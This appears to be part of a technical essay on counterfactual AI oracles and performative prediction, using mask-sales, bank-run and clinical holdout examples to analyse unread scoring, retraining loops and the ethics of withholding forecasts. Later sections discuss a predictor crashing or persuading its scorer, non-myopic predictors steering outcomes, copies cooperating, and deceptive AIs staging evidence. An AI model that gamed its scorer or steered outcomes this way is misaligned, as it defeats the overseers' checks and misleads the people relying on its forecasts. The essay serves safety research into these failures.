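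However, the guarantee covers only the questions, not the outcomes. A hidden day differs from a read day only in that shoppers have seen no forecast, and because of this difference, the published forecast of 20 masks is far below the 30,000 the shops then sell.

### Hiding answers only in a model

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) makes the unread event happen only inside a model. His oracle can only display text on a screen. Its learning system builds a model of the real world from observation. The oracle then makes a copy of the model in which people always see a blank screen, and picks the answer that best predicts what would happen there. It displays that answer on the real screen, where people read it.

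With this design the agency could publish a forecast every day. But the learning system has to predict the effect of a blank screen, and its records contain no blank screens. Holtman points out that Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures solve this problem, and interprets them as exploration, which is occasionally trying an action to learn what it does. He also suggests that a better learning system could use days when people asked about something else. For example, on a morning when the agency published only a forecast of umbrella sales, shoppers learned nothing about masks from it, so that morning resembles one with a blank screen.

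That could work for the mask agency, although a morning without the usual mask forecast might itself worry shoppers. It is harder for a forecast that people expect every day. The system could also compare days with different published figures to estimate what would happen on a day without one. If all the figures lay between 9 and 11, this estimate would depend mostly on the model's assumptions about shoppers' reactions far outside that range. Holtman's version therefore avoids the need to hide answers, but it relies on the model being right about a situation missing from its data and has no automatic check for when the model is wrong.

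### Is it the right question?

All these versions predict what happens if nobody reads the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people consult a predictor to act on its answer, so if the outcome depends on what they believe, the prediction describes a world they know they don't live in. He would rather ask what will happen once people have read the answer, and have a fixed rule determine the set of values the predictor reports, so that it can't choose among self-consistent forecasts. In a simple case, the set is an interval from the unread value to the self-consistent forecast that repeated updating reaches. Applied to the company that would earn 6, the same rule would give an interval from 6 to 10.5.

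The objection is strongest for an investor who wants to know what the company will earn after the forecast comes out. The published 6 is wrong, and the investor can't tell from the answer by how much. The objection is much weaker when people ask for a forecast in order to prevent what it predicts. Holtman notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A doctor who reads an alert for cardiac arrest wants to know what will happen to the patient if nobody responds. A predictor that allowed for her response would report a low risk for the patients the alert could save.

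## What does it cost to withhold answers?

A counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that nobody could use. Hiding more answers lets it learn faster but leaves more people without a forecast. The published forecasts will still be off by as much as readers change the outcome, no matter how many answers the developers hide.

### Learning from a small sample

Suppose people ask a predictor 10,000 yes-or-no questions a year, and the developers withhold 1% of the answers and can score only those 100. If the predictor uses the 100 scored questions to estimate how often some event happens, and the true rate is near one half, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If the developers could score all 10,000 answers, the standard error would be 0.5 points.

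| Share withheld | Questions scored per year | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 15.8 |
| 1% | 100 | 5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.5 |

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hidden answers, so halving it takes four times as many. The last row shows a predictor whose answers are never read.

The 100 questions also have to cover every subject people ask about. If they are spread evenly over twenty subjects, each subject gets five scored questions and a standard error of 22 points. A model that generalizes across subjects needs fewer examples, but how many fewer depends on how alike the subjects are. Forty scores from different shops on one hidden morning provide much less information about the city's demand than forty scores from different days, because the shops share the same weather and the same epidemic.

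The oracle's developers can first train it on frozen data, though, and use the hidden answers only to correct for whatever has changed since. The number of hidden answers therefore matters most for questions about things that are changing.

### Keeping up with a changing world

When the epidemic doubles demand for masks, the oracle gets its first evidence of the change on the next hidden day. The wait averages ten days if the agency hides one day in ten, and a hundred days if it hides one in a hundred. At the lower rate, there is a 74% chance that the first month contains no hidden day. A jump this large is obvious from a single hidden day's observation.

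Gradual change is harder to follow. Suppose the rate of some event rises by 10 percentage points a year, and the oracle estimates the current rate by averaging the hidden outcomes from the last T years. A short window contains few outcomes. A long one contains old outcomes, whose average age is T/2 years, so the estimate lags behind. With m hidden answers a year and a rate near one half that changes by r a year, the expected squared error is about

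0.25 / (mT) + (rT/2)².

The first term is sampling error and the second is the lag. Their sum is smallest when T³ = 1 / (2mr²).

| Share of 10,000 answers withheld | Best window | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 months | 6.9 |
| 10% | 4.4 months | 3.2 |
| 100% | 2 months | 1.5 |

A frozen predictor that started out exactly right would be off by 10 points after one year and 20 after two. Even with 1% of answers withheld, the oracle is more accurate within about eight months, and its advantage keeps growing. But withholding ten times as many answers only cuts the oracle's error by a factor of about 2.2, the cube root of ten. An oracle that extrapolated the trend could do better than the table shows, for as long as the trend lasted.

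### Questions that resolve slowly or need a judge

The calculation assumes that the scorer learns each outcome immediately. If the question is whether a new company will survive for three years, the latest scores describe companies founded three years ago. If survival chances are changing by 10 points a year, the estimate will be off by about 30 points, no matter how many answers the developers hide.

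They must also keep each answer hidden for the whole three years, while the mask agency has to hide its answers for only a day. They can't get around this by asking a second oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the first oracle might anticipate this, and would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

Some outcomes, such as whether a research project succeeded, are hard for software to check because they are a matter of judgement. A panel could still grade the project after five years without seeing the forecast, and software could compare the grade with the forecast. This doesn't work if the answer is a plan or an explanation, because a judge would have to read it.

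It also fails when the answer decides what gets tried. Suppose a funder wants to know which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking their low-bandwidth oracle, whose short answers people do read, then funding both its choice and a project picked at random. They would reward the oracle by how much better its choice turned out. A counterfactual oracle can't learn this way, because it is scored only when its answer is hidden, and funding its choice would mean acting on that answer. The funder would then have to choose without its advice, and would never learn how the rejected projects would have done.

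### The error that more data cannot remove

Once the oracle has caught up with the epidemic, the agency publishes a forecast of 20,000 and the shops sell 30,000. The forecast is off by 10,000, all of it own-effect error. The frozen forecast was off by 15,000, but only 5,000 of that was own-effect error. The oracle has removed the error from drift but doubled the own-effect error, because readers react more strongly to a higher forecast.

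| Sales with no forecast | Frozen forecast | Sales after it | Oracle's forecast | Sales after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| 20 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| 40 | 10 | 45 | 40 | 60 |

Sales always exceed the oracle's forecast by half the forecast's value. In the first row, the frozen forecast matches sales only because its two errors cancel.

Own-effect error is not always a loss, as with the cardiac arrest alert. Zezulka and Genin argue that anyone who allocates help needs to know what would happen without it. In one example, an employment office predicts who will stay out of work for a long time, and caseworkers use the predictions to assign scarce training places. Some policymakers want to reserve the best courses for people at moderate risk because they believe those at high risk won't benefit. If the office does this, the high-risk workers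 get no training and stay unemployed, as predicted. A predictor that allowed for its own effect would be accurate here and would make the result look inevitable. Zezulka and Genin's earlier study of Swiss records found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most from them.

This is a good reason not to seek self-consistent forecasts in an employment office, but it doesn't fully justify unread scoring. Zezulka and Genin want predictions of what would happen under each available decision, such as training or no training. An unread answer predicts what happens when people decide as they usually do. A model scored on unread answers would repeat the mistake about asthmatics with pneumonia, because doctors who never saw a risk score would still send them straight to intensive care.

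### How many answers to withhold

Medical statisticians have worked out the trade-off between hiding too few answers and hiding too many. *Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) considers risk scores that help doctors decide whom to treat. It proposes a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. The next version of the score is trained only on these patients, so that successful treatment prompted by the old score doesn't make dangerous conditions look mild.

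If N patients pass through the system and n of them are in the holdout set, the expected total cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose doctor has a score trained on n people. The cost could be the number of illnesses, or it could include the expense of treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues make four assumptions:

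- The cost for a patient without a score doesn't depend on how many others go without.
- More training data makes the score more useful.
- A score trained on enough data beats having none, and a score trained on too little is worse than none.
- Each extra patient in the training data helps less than the one before.

They prove that the holdout set then has a best size. Total cost falls as the set grows towards that size and rises beyond it. The best size is always larger than the sample needed to make a score as good as no score.

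The best size has a simple formula if we also assume that k₂(n) = c/n, so that doubling the data halves the loss from inaccuracy. With losses measured relative to a perfect score, the total is k₁n + cN/n − c, which is smallest at n = √(cN/k₁). For example, the invented values k₁ = 1, c = 100 and N = 10,000 give a best size of n = 1,000.

| Patients without a score | Cost to them | Cost of inaccuracy to the rest | Total |
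|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| 250 | 250 | 3,900 | 4,150 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,900 |
| 1,750 | 1,750 | 471 | 2,221 |

The best holdout size is 1,000 patients, or 10%. Holding out 250 more than doubles the cost, while holding out 1,750 raises it by about a sixth, so Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side. With a million patients, the best size is 10,000, or 1%. A widely used predictor can therefore withhold a much smaller share of its answers than a niche one.

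The assumption that the cost to unscored patients stays fixed could fail if doctors learn from experience which patients the score flags and apply what they learn to patients without a score. One remedy is to have different doctors treat the two groups.

The main worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy involving high blood pressure. Doctors use the score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues imagine a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score that is updated every five years, so N is 400,000. They estimate that 12,684 women, about 3%, should go without a score. Those women would have a 2.354% risk of pre-eclampsia, compared with 2.034% for the rest. Multiplying the difference by 12,684 gives about 41 extra cases in the holdout set, out of 8,177 expected among all 400,000 pregnancies.

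Nobody has run this holdout. The estimates come from published rates and synthetic data, and the benefit of the score is less certain than the decimals suggest. The risk without a score comes from a study in which about 2.7% of women developed pre-eclampsia, while the calculation for scored women starts from a different group with a rate of about 2.5%. That difference is nearly as large as the benefit attributed to the score. If the score helps less than estimated, withholding it does less harm, and the best holdout set would be larger than 12,684.

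The theorem on total cost also includes a term that no holdout set, however large, can remove. This term grows with the number of patients, the speed at which risks change and the time between updates. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the held-out pregnancies late in each five-year period, so that the new score learns from the most recent cases. If developers also update more often as the number of patients, N, grows, the total cost can grow as slowly as N to the power 2/3, so a thousand times as many patients would bring a hundred times the cost. Under the same assumptions, the total cost of a score that nobody updates grows at least in proportion to N.

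### Holdouts in practice

Holdout sets for updating medical scores are still mostly a proposal. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) say holdout sets are not yet standard in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. One of their test cases is SPARRA, which gives Scottish family doctors a monthly estimate of each patient's risk of emergency hospital admission within a year. When some of the same researchers updated SPARRA, there was no plan for a holdout, so they gave each patient the higher of the old score and a newly fitted one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say this workaround won't work in general.

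A Welsh trial of a similar score came closer. Groups started using the score at different times, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison (a stepped-wedge design). The trial was meant to measure how the score affected patients and the use of health services, not to collect data for the next version, but the same random group could in principle serve both purposes.

Withholding answers should be easier where little is at stake. Chislett and colleagues suggest it may be trivial for a social media platform that predicts whether someone will click an advertisement, though they don't name a platform that does it.

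### Is it fair to withhold a useful prediction?

A doctor is supposed to use whatever would help her patient, and a holdout stops her from using a score that would. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that in many circumstances it is unethical not to have a holdout, because without one the score becomes inaccurate for everybody, whereas a holdout confines the harm to a small group. But this argument weighs harm to some people against benefit to others. The women who go without a score in one five-year period bear the extra risk, and the women in the next period get the better score.

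Medical trials expose patients to similar inequalities, and doctors usually justify them by equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which treatment is better. Chislett and colleagues admit that this defence doesn't apply here, except perhaps when a score is new. If doctors know that a score helps, there is no uncertainty, and if it doesn't help, they have no reason to use it. Chislett and colleagues argue instead that a score gets worse if nobody updates it, unlike the stable standard of care in a trial, and that the holdout is there to restore it.

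Asking for consent would answer much of the objection, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a score trained on them would be less accurate for the kinds of people who rarely volunteer. In Britain, doctors don't need patients' consent to use a score, and the law doesn't necessarily require consent to train one on patients' records. Chislett and colleagues think that deliberately withholding a useful score may be different, and that doing it secretly could damage trust in the health service. A patient who doesn't know about the holdout would reasonably expect a score if one were possible. However, patients in the holdout can still have every treatment that the others can. Withholding the score from whole hospitals or districts at least gives all of a doctor's patients the same care, but it makes care depend on where people live.

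Withholding scores matters more when the stakes are higher. Chislett and colleagues think a holdout is defensible for SPARRA, because the emergency admissions it predicts over the coming year are rarely imminent and the score is only one of many things a family doctor considers. They reject a holdout for the Epic Sepsis Model, which checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection. They call it a "gross violation" of research ethics, because a missed alert could kill and the patients are too ill to give meaningful consent. They hold this view even though an inaccurate score would also do more harm there than in SPARRA.

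Developers can reduce the loss by giving people a substitute for the withheld answer. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be reasonable to give held-out patients a score based only on expert opinion, without telling doctors which patients have it. The mask agency could similarly publish a human forecaster's figure on hidden days, as long as the forecaster works independently of the oracle. If that figure is 20, the shops sell 30 on hidden days, and the oracle learns to predict 30. When the agency publishes 30, sales are 35. The error is 5 instead of 10, because hidden days are now more like the days when people read the oracle's forecast.

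Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues conclude that where even one missing answer is unacceptable, people must accept a worse score. If urgent medical questions were exempt from withholding, a general-purpose predictor would get no new scored answers to them. It could keep learning about mask sales, but on the medical questions it would have to rely on frozen data and whatever it could infer from other subjects.

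## When can influence return despite unread scoring?

On a hidden day, only the automatic scorer reads the predictor's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call their design safe only as long as no answer can manipulate that scorer. Suppose the mask agency accepts answers in free text, and one odd string crashes the scoring program so that it records a perfect score of 0. If sales are equally likely to be 8,000 or 12,000, the honest answer of 10 averages −4 on hidden days. The predictor can't tell hidden days from the others, so it would give the odd string every day, and people would read it on nine days out of ten.

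Using a language model to score written answers would add another weakness, because a persuasive answer might earn a high mark without being accurate. The agency could fix this by making the scorer very simple and accepting only a number from 0 to 40 with one decimal place, which leaves 401 possible answers and almost no room for an attack. It could also record the day's sales before the scorer opens the answer, so that the answer can't change the recorded figure.

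The sales figures need the same protection. If the statistics office estimates sales at shops that fail to report, and bases those estimates on the agency's recent forecasts, then part of the recorded outcome comes from the predictor's earlier answers.

### When another forecast fills the gap

People who miss a forecast may look for another one. Suppose the agency hides predictor A's answer and then asks predictor B the same question, and B's answer also has a one in ten chance of staying hidden. Let E₁ be the event that A's answer stays hidden and E₂ the event that B's does. The agency wants to know E(F | E₁, E₂), the average sales when nobody reads any forecast, which is 10. But the scorer checks A whenever A's answer stays hidden, so A learns E(F | E₁), which includes days when people read B.

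B is scored only when both answers stay hidden, so it learns to answer 10. When the agency publishes that 10, the shops sell 15. A therefore learns to answer 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 10 = 14.5. With a long line of substitutes, each consulted when the one before it is silent, A's answer would approach 18.2, close to the self-consistent forecast of 20. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking the second predictor. The agency could instead score A only when B's answer also stays hidden, but would then collect a tenth as many scores for A.

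The same problem arises when different organisations each run their own predictor. Rubi and Johannes imagine in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that OpenAI and DeepMind both ask counterfactual oracles about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which nobody reads its own answer but people do read the other company's. Rubi and Johannes argue that the two oracles can agree only on a self-consistent forecast. How close they come to one depends on how often each answer stays hidden and on how readers react. If shoppers react to one published mask forecast as strongly as to two, and each agency hides one answer in ten, both predictors settle on 18.2.

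A second predictor can make the run on the newspaper's bank self-sustaining again. Suppose two newspapers each publish a predictor's estimate of the chance that the bank fails, and depositors run if either estimate is 50% or higher. If both predictors say 20%, the bank fails 20% of the time and both are right. But if both predict a run, then when one newspaper's estimate is hidden, the other newspaper still publishes its own nine times out of ten, and in those cases the bank fails 99% of the time. The rest of the time, both estimates are hidden and the bank fails 20% of the time. Each predictor is scored only when its own estimate is hidden, and the bank fails in 91% of those cases, so each learns to say 91% and the runs continue.

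Selection among models could then favour runs even though the developers score only hidden answers. Suppose a company sells one version of its predictor to both newspapers in a country and tries different versions in different countries. Versions that predict 91% have an average log loss of 0.30 nats on hidden answers, against 0.50 for versions that predict 20%. A company that keeps the most accurate version would keep one that causes runs.

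Developers can fix this with a shared random draw that hides both answers on the same days. The bank then has a 20% chance of failing on each hidden day, and both predictors learn to forecast 20%. Without a shared draw, developers could use only the days when every answer happens to be hidden, which is one day in a thousand if three predictors each independently hide one answer in ten. But a shared draw requires cooperation from rival companies and any other forecaster whose figures affect the outcome, and it leaves the public with no forecast on hidden days.

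Users can also undo the hiding by asking one predictor the same question in different words. Rubi and Johannes expect this because operators will want answers to all their questions. If ten people ask about today's mask sales and each answer has an independent one in ten chance of staying hidden, all ten stay hidden once in ten billion times. Almost every scored answer would then come from a day when people read another version of it. The agency can avoid this by making one random draw each day to decide whether to hide all the answers that bear on that day's sales. It still has to decide which answers those are, since shoppers can also learn something about masks from a forecast of infections.

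### When people notice the silence

Even if nobody finds another forecast, people may react to the missing one. Suppose depositors take a blank space in the newspaper as a sign that the editors are hiding something, and enough of them withdraw their money that the bank fails 60% of the time. The predictor learns from the days when its forecast is hidden, so it learns to predict 60%. When the newspaper publishes that forecast, it is above the 50% threshold and causes a full run, even though training never rewarded the predictor for causing one.

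The newspaper can reduce this effect by announcing the random schedule in advance, so that readers can't infer anything about the bank from a blank space. It can also fill the space. Rubi and Johannes suggest having the oracle predict a world in which a simpler system with fixed answers replaces it. If the mask agency always published 10 on hidden days, the shops would sell 15 and the predictor would learn to answer 15. Publishing 15 would lead to sales of 17.5, so the forecast would be off by 2.5 instead of 5.

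But the predictor must have no influence over the substitute. If the agency filled each gap with the predictor's latest published figure, hidden-day sales would be 10 plus half of that figure. The predictor's answers would climb from 10 to 15, then to 17.5, and on towards 20, just as if the agency had scored it on published forecasts.

### Forecasts about a world that will not occur

Even if the hiding works perfectly, the published forecast describes a day when nobody read it, and Heitzig objected that readers know they don't live in that world. A forum discussion of a different puzzle helps show when this matters. In *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, Leong considers an oracle that announces its prediction, knows how its audience will react, and is always right.

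A gambler can bet on the Yankees, who win 90% of their games, or on the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees pays 1 if it wins and loses 2 if it fails, while a bet on the Red Sox pays 2 or loses 1. An oracle tells the gambler whether he will win his bet. If he always bets on the Red Sox, he loses 90% of the time, yet that bet seems better whatever the oracle says, because winning 2 is better than winning 1 and losing 1 is better than losing 2. According to Leong, the gambler's mistake is to apply the prediction to the bet he doesn't place. The oracle can truthfully tell someone who will bet on the Yankees that he will win, but it would not have said so if he were going to respond by betting on the Red Sox.

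Commenters disagreed about whether such predictions are useful. One suspected that they contain no information anybody can act on. Another replied that if the oracle predicts a taxi will arrive in one minute, you may as well fetch your coat. The response was that the oracle in these puzzles instead makes claims like "you will grab your coat in time for the taxi". The taxi forecast is useful because it is about something the listener's decision doesn't change. One commenter added that it would also be useful to know what would follow from each available choice.

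A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it avoids part of the gambler's difficulty, because its reader knows which situation it describes. A counterfactual oracle's answer about when the taxi will arrive stays true after the passenger reads it. If she asks whether she will catch the taxi, the answer may be no, because without a forecast she would have left her coat upstairs. After reading it, she fetches the coat and catches the taxi. The forecast helped her even though it turned out wrong. But it would mislead a driver deciding whether to wait.

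Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if its best answer is the same whether or not people receive an answer. For these questions, the difference between the two worlds does no harm. Their question about 26 fictional companies would qualify if the network published forecasts for all of them. The figures would be too low, but the ranking would stay the same, so an investor could still pick the best company. The worst questions are those in which naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, as with a forecast that a particular bank will collapse.

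### Does the predictor aim only at today's score?

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument also requires the predictor to be myopic, meaning that it aims only at its score on the present question. Ending the predictor's run after each answer doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't determine what the trained network aims at.

Suppose again that daily sales are 8,000 or 12,000 with equal chance. If the agency ever publishes a forecast of 12,000, the city will introduce permanent rationing, and the shops will sell exactly 10,000 masks every day after that. Measured in thousands of masks, an honest answer of 10 has an average squared error of 4 on hidden days, and an answer of 12 has an error of 8. Since one day in ten stays hidden, answering 12 today adds 0.4 to the expected loss. But there is a nine in ten chance that people read the answer, and the rationing then reduces the average loss on each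 later day by 0.4. The expected reduction is 0.36 a day, which exceeds the added loss after two days. A predictor that aimed at its total score would therefore answer 12, while a myopic one would answer 10.

Training may not distinguish between these aims, because both lead to the same answer, and so to the same corrections, whenever today's answer can't affect tomorrow's questions or outcomes. Rubi and Johannes think it is at least plausible that ordinary training produces a myopic predictor. A commenter objected that oracles would obviously be myopic by default. One of the two agreed that this was more likely than not, but replied that no gradient pushes towards myopia and that nobody could yet guarantee it or test for it. Another commenter warned that training a model on people's approval of its answers, a common step in making chatbots, can introduce longer-term aims.

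Choosing among versions can have the same effect even if no network has a long-term aim. If developers kept the version with the lowest total error over a year, they would favour any version that happened to trigger rationing in its city, unless they compared all versions on the same hidden days.

Questions that take years to resolve create a further risk. Suppose the predictor forecasts that a new company will survive for three years, and nobody reads the forecast. In the second year, an investor asks it whether to put money into that company. A predictor that aims to be right in hindsight could recommend the investment to make its earlier forecast come true. One fix would be to hide every answer about the company until the three years are over.

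Rubi and Johannes add that even a myopic predictor might cooperate with its copies. It could reason that they will choose as it does, and so accept a worse score now because the copies' making the same choice makes its own question easier. The forum post *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* argues that such cooperation would defeat counterfactual oracles in general.

### Other AI systems in the predicted world

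Unread scoring keeps the predictor's own answer from affecting the outcome, but the world it predicts still contains other AI systems. This does little harm when the answer is only a number, as with mask sales, but it matters more when people ask for text, such as the best paper on AI safety that will appear next year. To predict the text, the predictor has to consider who is likely to write it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares this with predicting a very strong game of chess. In 1990 the most likely players were human masters, but by 2022 they were almost certainly machines. If the most likely author of the paper is an AI with harmful aims, an accurate predictor will give people its best guess of what that AI would write, even though the predictor has no harmful aims of its own.

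As a remedy, the paper proposes asking about a world in which people ignore AI predictions or have none, but it finds problems with both options. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a world in which they do may seem so strange that the most likely explanation is that a deceptive AI has already taken control. The paper suggests hiding answers with a random number generator, which would make their absence less strange, but the predictor might still suspect that somebody had tampered with the generator. And if other predictors try to guess what this one would have answered, its answer affects that world even though nobody reads it. The paper concludes that the predicted world probably has to contain no powerful AI at all.

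Developers could describe such a world by supposing an event that slows AI development, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories. But the less likely the event, the more likely it is that a deceptive AI staged the evidence for it. Suppose the predictor gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that such an AI already exists and could stage any evidence the question mentions. If the event has a 1 in 10 chance of happening naturally, the probability that the AI staged the evidence is about 1%. If the event has a 1 in a million chance, that probability rises to 99.9%, and the predictor's answer will mostly be a guess at what the AI wants people to read.

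A world without AI may also be too different from ours to be useful. Rubi and Johannes note that it might still produce good research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying the release of powerful AI. Deciding which systems to exclude from such a world is also hard, since ordinary trading software and even human forecasters can make self-fulfilling predictions. Developers also can't train a predictor for that world by hiding answers. The mask agency can withhold its forecast one day in ten, but nobody can remove AI from the world for a day, so no recorded outcome would correct the predictor if its picture of that world were wrong.

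## Does updating the predictor bring the feedback loop back?

Suppose the mask agency's forecasts are 5,000 too low, so it starts retraining its predictor every month on the latest month's sales. The first forecast, 10,000, was based on records from before there were any forecasts. The shops sold 15,000 masks, so the retrained predictor forecasts 15,000. Sales then rise to 17,500, which becomes the next forecast. The following forecasts are 18,750 and 19,375, approaching the self-consistent forecast of 20,000.

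The agency closed the data set before each run, so no version could improve its score through the sales its own answers would cause. But from the second version on, the records contain the effects of earlier versions.

Keeping the old records slows this down. Suppose the agency trains on every month so far, starting with one month from before the forecasts began, and the predictor averages them. The first five forecasts are then 10, 12.5, 13.75, 14.5 and 15.1 thousand masks. They still approach 20,000, but they take about 127 retrainings to get within 1,000 masks of it, compared with four when the agency uses only the latest month.

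### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo and colleagues worked out a condition under which this process converges. Developers fit the best model to the data that the last model produced, deploy it, collect new data and repeat. The condition uses three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can shift when the model shifts by one unit.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.
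- γ is the least amount by which that slope must rise for each unit the model moves, so the loss curves upward at least as sharply as a certain parabola.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single self-consistent model from any starting point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, writes the speed of convergence as

‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)^t ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖,

where θ_t is the model after t retrainings and θ_PS is the self-consistent one.

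Suppose two versions of a model differ by d. The data they produce differ by at most εd, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβd. Since that slope rises by at least γ for each unit the model moves, the two retrained models differ by at most εβd/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings them closer, so all starting points lead to the same model.

For the mask forecast with squared error, the loss is (p − y)² and its slope is 2(p − y). The slope changes by 2 for each unit of p or y, so β and γ are both 2, and the limit γ/β is 1. The strength of the shoppers' reaction, ε, is 0.5, which is below the limit. Each retraining halves the distance to 20, from 10 to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. The table shows the results for other strengths.

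| Strength of reaction | Forecasts (thousands) | Where they go |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.8 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 10, 18, 24.4, 29.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | up without limit |
| 1.2 | 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7 | up without limit, ever faster |

Smaller update steps don't help when the reaction is too strong. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses an example of the same form as the mask city, a base plus a constant times the prediction. It finds that gradient descent also diverges above the limit, whatever its step size.

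The theorem's conditions are strict, and Perdomo and colleagues show by example that retraining can fail if any one of them does not hold. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights, so the theorem does not cover language models. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which would not be true in an epidemic. If underlying demand doubles, the self-consistent forecast jumps from 20 to 40, and the series has to start converging toward the new value.

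Jumps in people's reactions are another obstacle, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that they are common wherever decision-makers act when a prediction crosses a threshold. In the city that rations masks when the forecast exceeds 12, for example, a forecast of 10 leads to sales of 15, a forecast of 15 triggers rationing and sales of 8, and a forecast of 8 leads to sales of 15 again. With monthly retraining, the forecast would alternate between 15 and 8 forever.

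When several forecasts are self-consistent, training on mixed records can move the series of predictors from one to another. Suppose newspapers in one country print a 20% risk for weak banks and newspapers in another print 99%, and both turn out right. A developer pools equal numbers of records from the two countries without noting which forecast each bank's depositors had read. About 60% of the banks in the pool failed, so the new predictor predicts 60%. Publishing that forecast starts runs in both countries because it is above the 50% threshold, and the next version will predict 99%.

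### Retraining without steering

None of these loops requires a predictor that aims for a particular outcome, or training that rewards one. An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how settling on a self-consistent forecast differs from steering the outcome. In it, a coin lands heads 70% of the time if nobody publishes a forecast. For each percentage point a published forecast is above 50%, the chance of heads rises by a tenth of a point.

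| Forecast | How often the coin lands heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | 0.2020 |
| 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| 75% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

Retraining moves the forecast from 70% to 72% and then to 72.2%, where it stays. A predictor that maximized its expected score would forecast 75%, exaggerating slightly to make heads more certain. Retraining doesn't reach 75%, because each run treats the recorded outcomes as fixed.

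Retraining can even settle on the worst-scoring answer. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen when ε lies between half of γ/β and γ/β, which is inside the range where retraining reliably converges. Suppose the outcome is 0.75 times the forecast, and the loss is half the squared error minus half the square of the outcome, as for a business that wants both accurate forecasts and large sales. A forecast of 4 gives an outcome of 3 and a loss of −4. The retrained forecast is 3, with a loss of −2.25, and later forecasts shrink towards zero, where the loss is 0. Each round of retraining makes the score worse, while a system that steered for its score would have raised the forecast.

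Retraining rewards steering when developers use the results to compare answers. Suppose a newspaper prints the predictor's forecast that a weak bank has a 99% chance of failing, and the bank fails. The developers can add the failure to the next data set, so that the next version learns that this bank failed. Or they can treat the printed forecast as a success because it scored well, and train the next version to give more answers like it. Since printed forecasts of 99% score better on average than printed forecasts of 20%, the second method teaches the predictor to answer 99%, even though both methods use the same newspaper records.

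Training on the facts alone doesn't create this preference, but it may fail to remove an existing one. As Hudson warned, a predictor trained on old data may have learned to give whatever answer scores best. If such a predictor gives 99% for weak banks, 99% of them fail, so the new records match its answers and training has nothing to correct. With the gradual depositors, retraining would lower its exaggerated answer of 97% to 90%, but banks would keep failing. Scoring the predictor on hidden answers would expose the preference in both cases.

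### A series of frozen runs

Bengio and colleagues allow developers to retrain the Scientist AI. If developers observe the effects of a predictor's answers, they may use those observations only as ordinary records, added to a larger data set for a later training run. Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor gains nothing by manipulating the data that people will collect later, because the current run trains only on data that already exist.

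That is correct for a single run, but in a series of runs the first predictor's answers become part of the past that the second learns from. The formal rule still holds, because it only forbids the second predictor's answers from influencing its own training data. But if both predictors have the same design and give similar answers, the second will learn from a world already shaped by answers much like its own. The requirement that nobody construct the data to produce a particular effect also becomes harder to check, because developers have to consider whether an earlier predictor tampered with the records, as well as whether people did.

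The bound on dangerous predictors applies to each training run, so the risk adds up. If each run has at most a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous predictor, monthly retraining for ten years, or 120 runs, has at most a 1.2 in 10,000 chance of producing at least one. This is still small, but the bound assumes every run starts from random weights. Developers could save computation by starting each run from the previous model. The share of dangerous predictors at the start would then depend on what the last run produced, and the argument that random networks are too incoherent to pursue anything would no longer apply.

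A harder case is when a developer retrains several product lines by the rules and keeps whichever performs best in use. Requirement 3.36 applies within a training process, so the developer could obey it in every run and still choose between the finished lines by their live results. But Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariant training more broadly in their introduction. That definition also rules out letting deployment outcomes "shape the selection of future Predictors", so under it the developer has broken the rule.

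The broader rule is necessary because selection among lines can work fast. Suppose a hundred companies in a hundred countries each have their own line, and one line has a scaffold that releases a 99% chance of a run for weak banks. Each year, the industry drops all but the ten most accurate lines, and each survivor's settings spread to ten countries. After one year, ten lines announce bank runs, and after two years all hundred do, even though all the training used frozen data and never rewarded a predictor for its influence.

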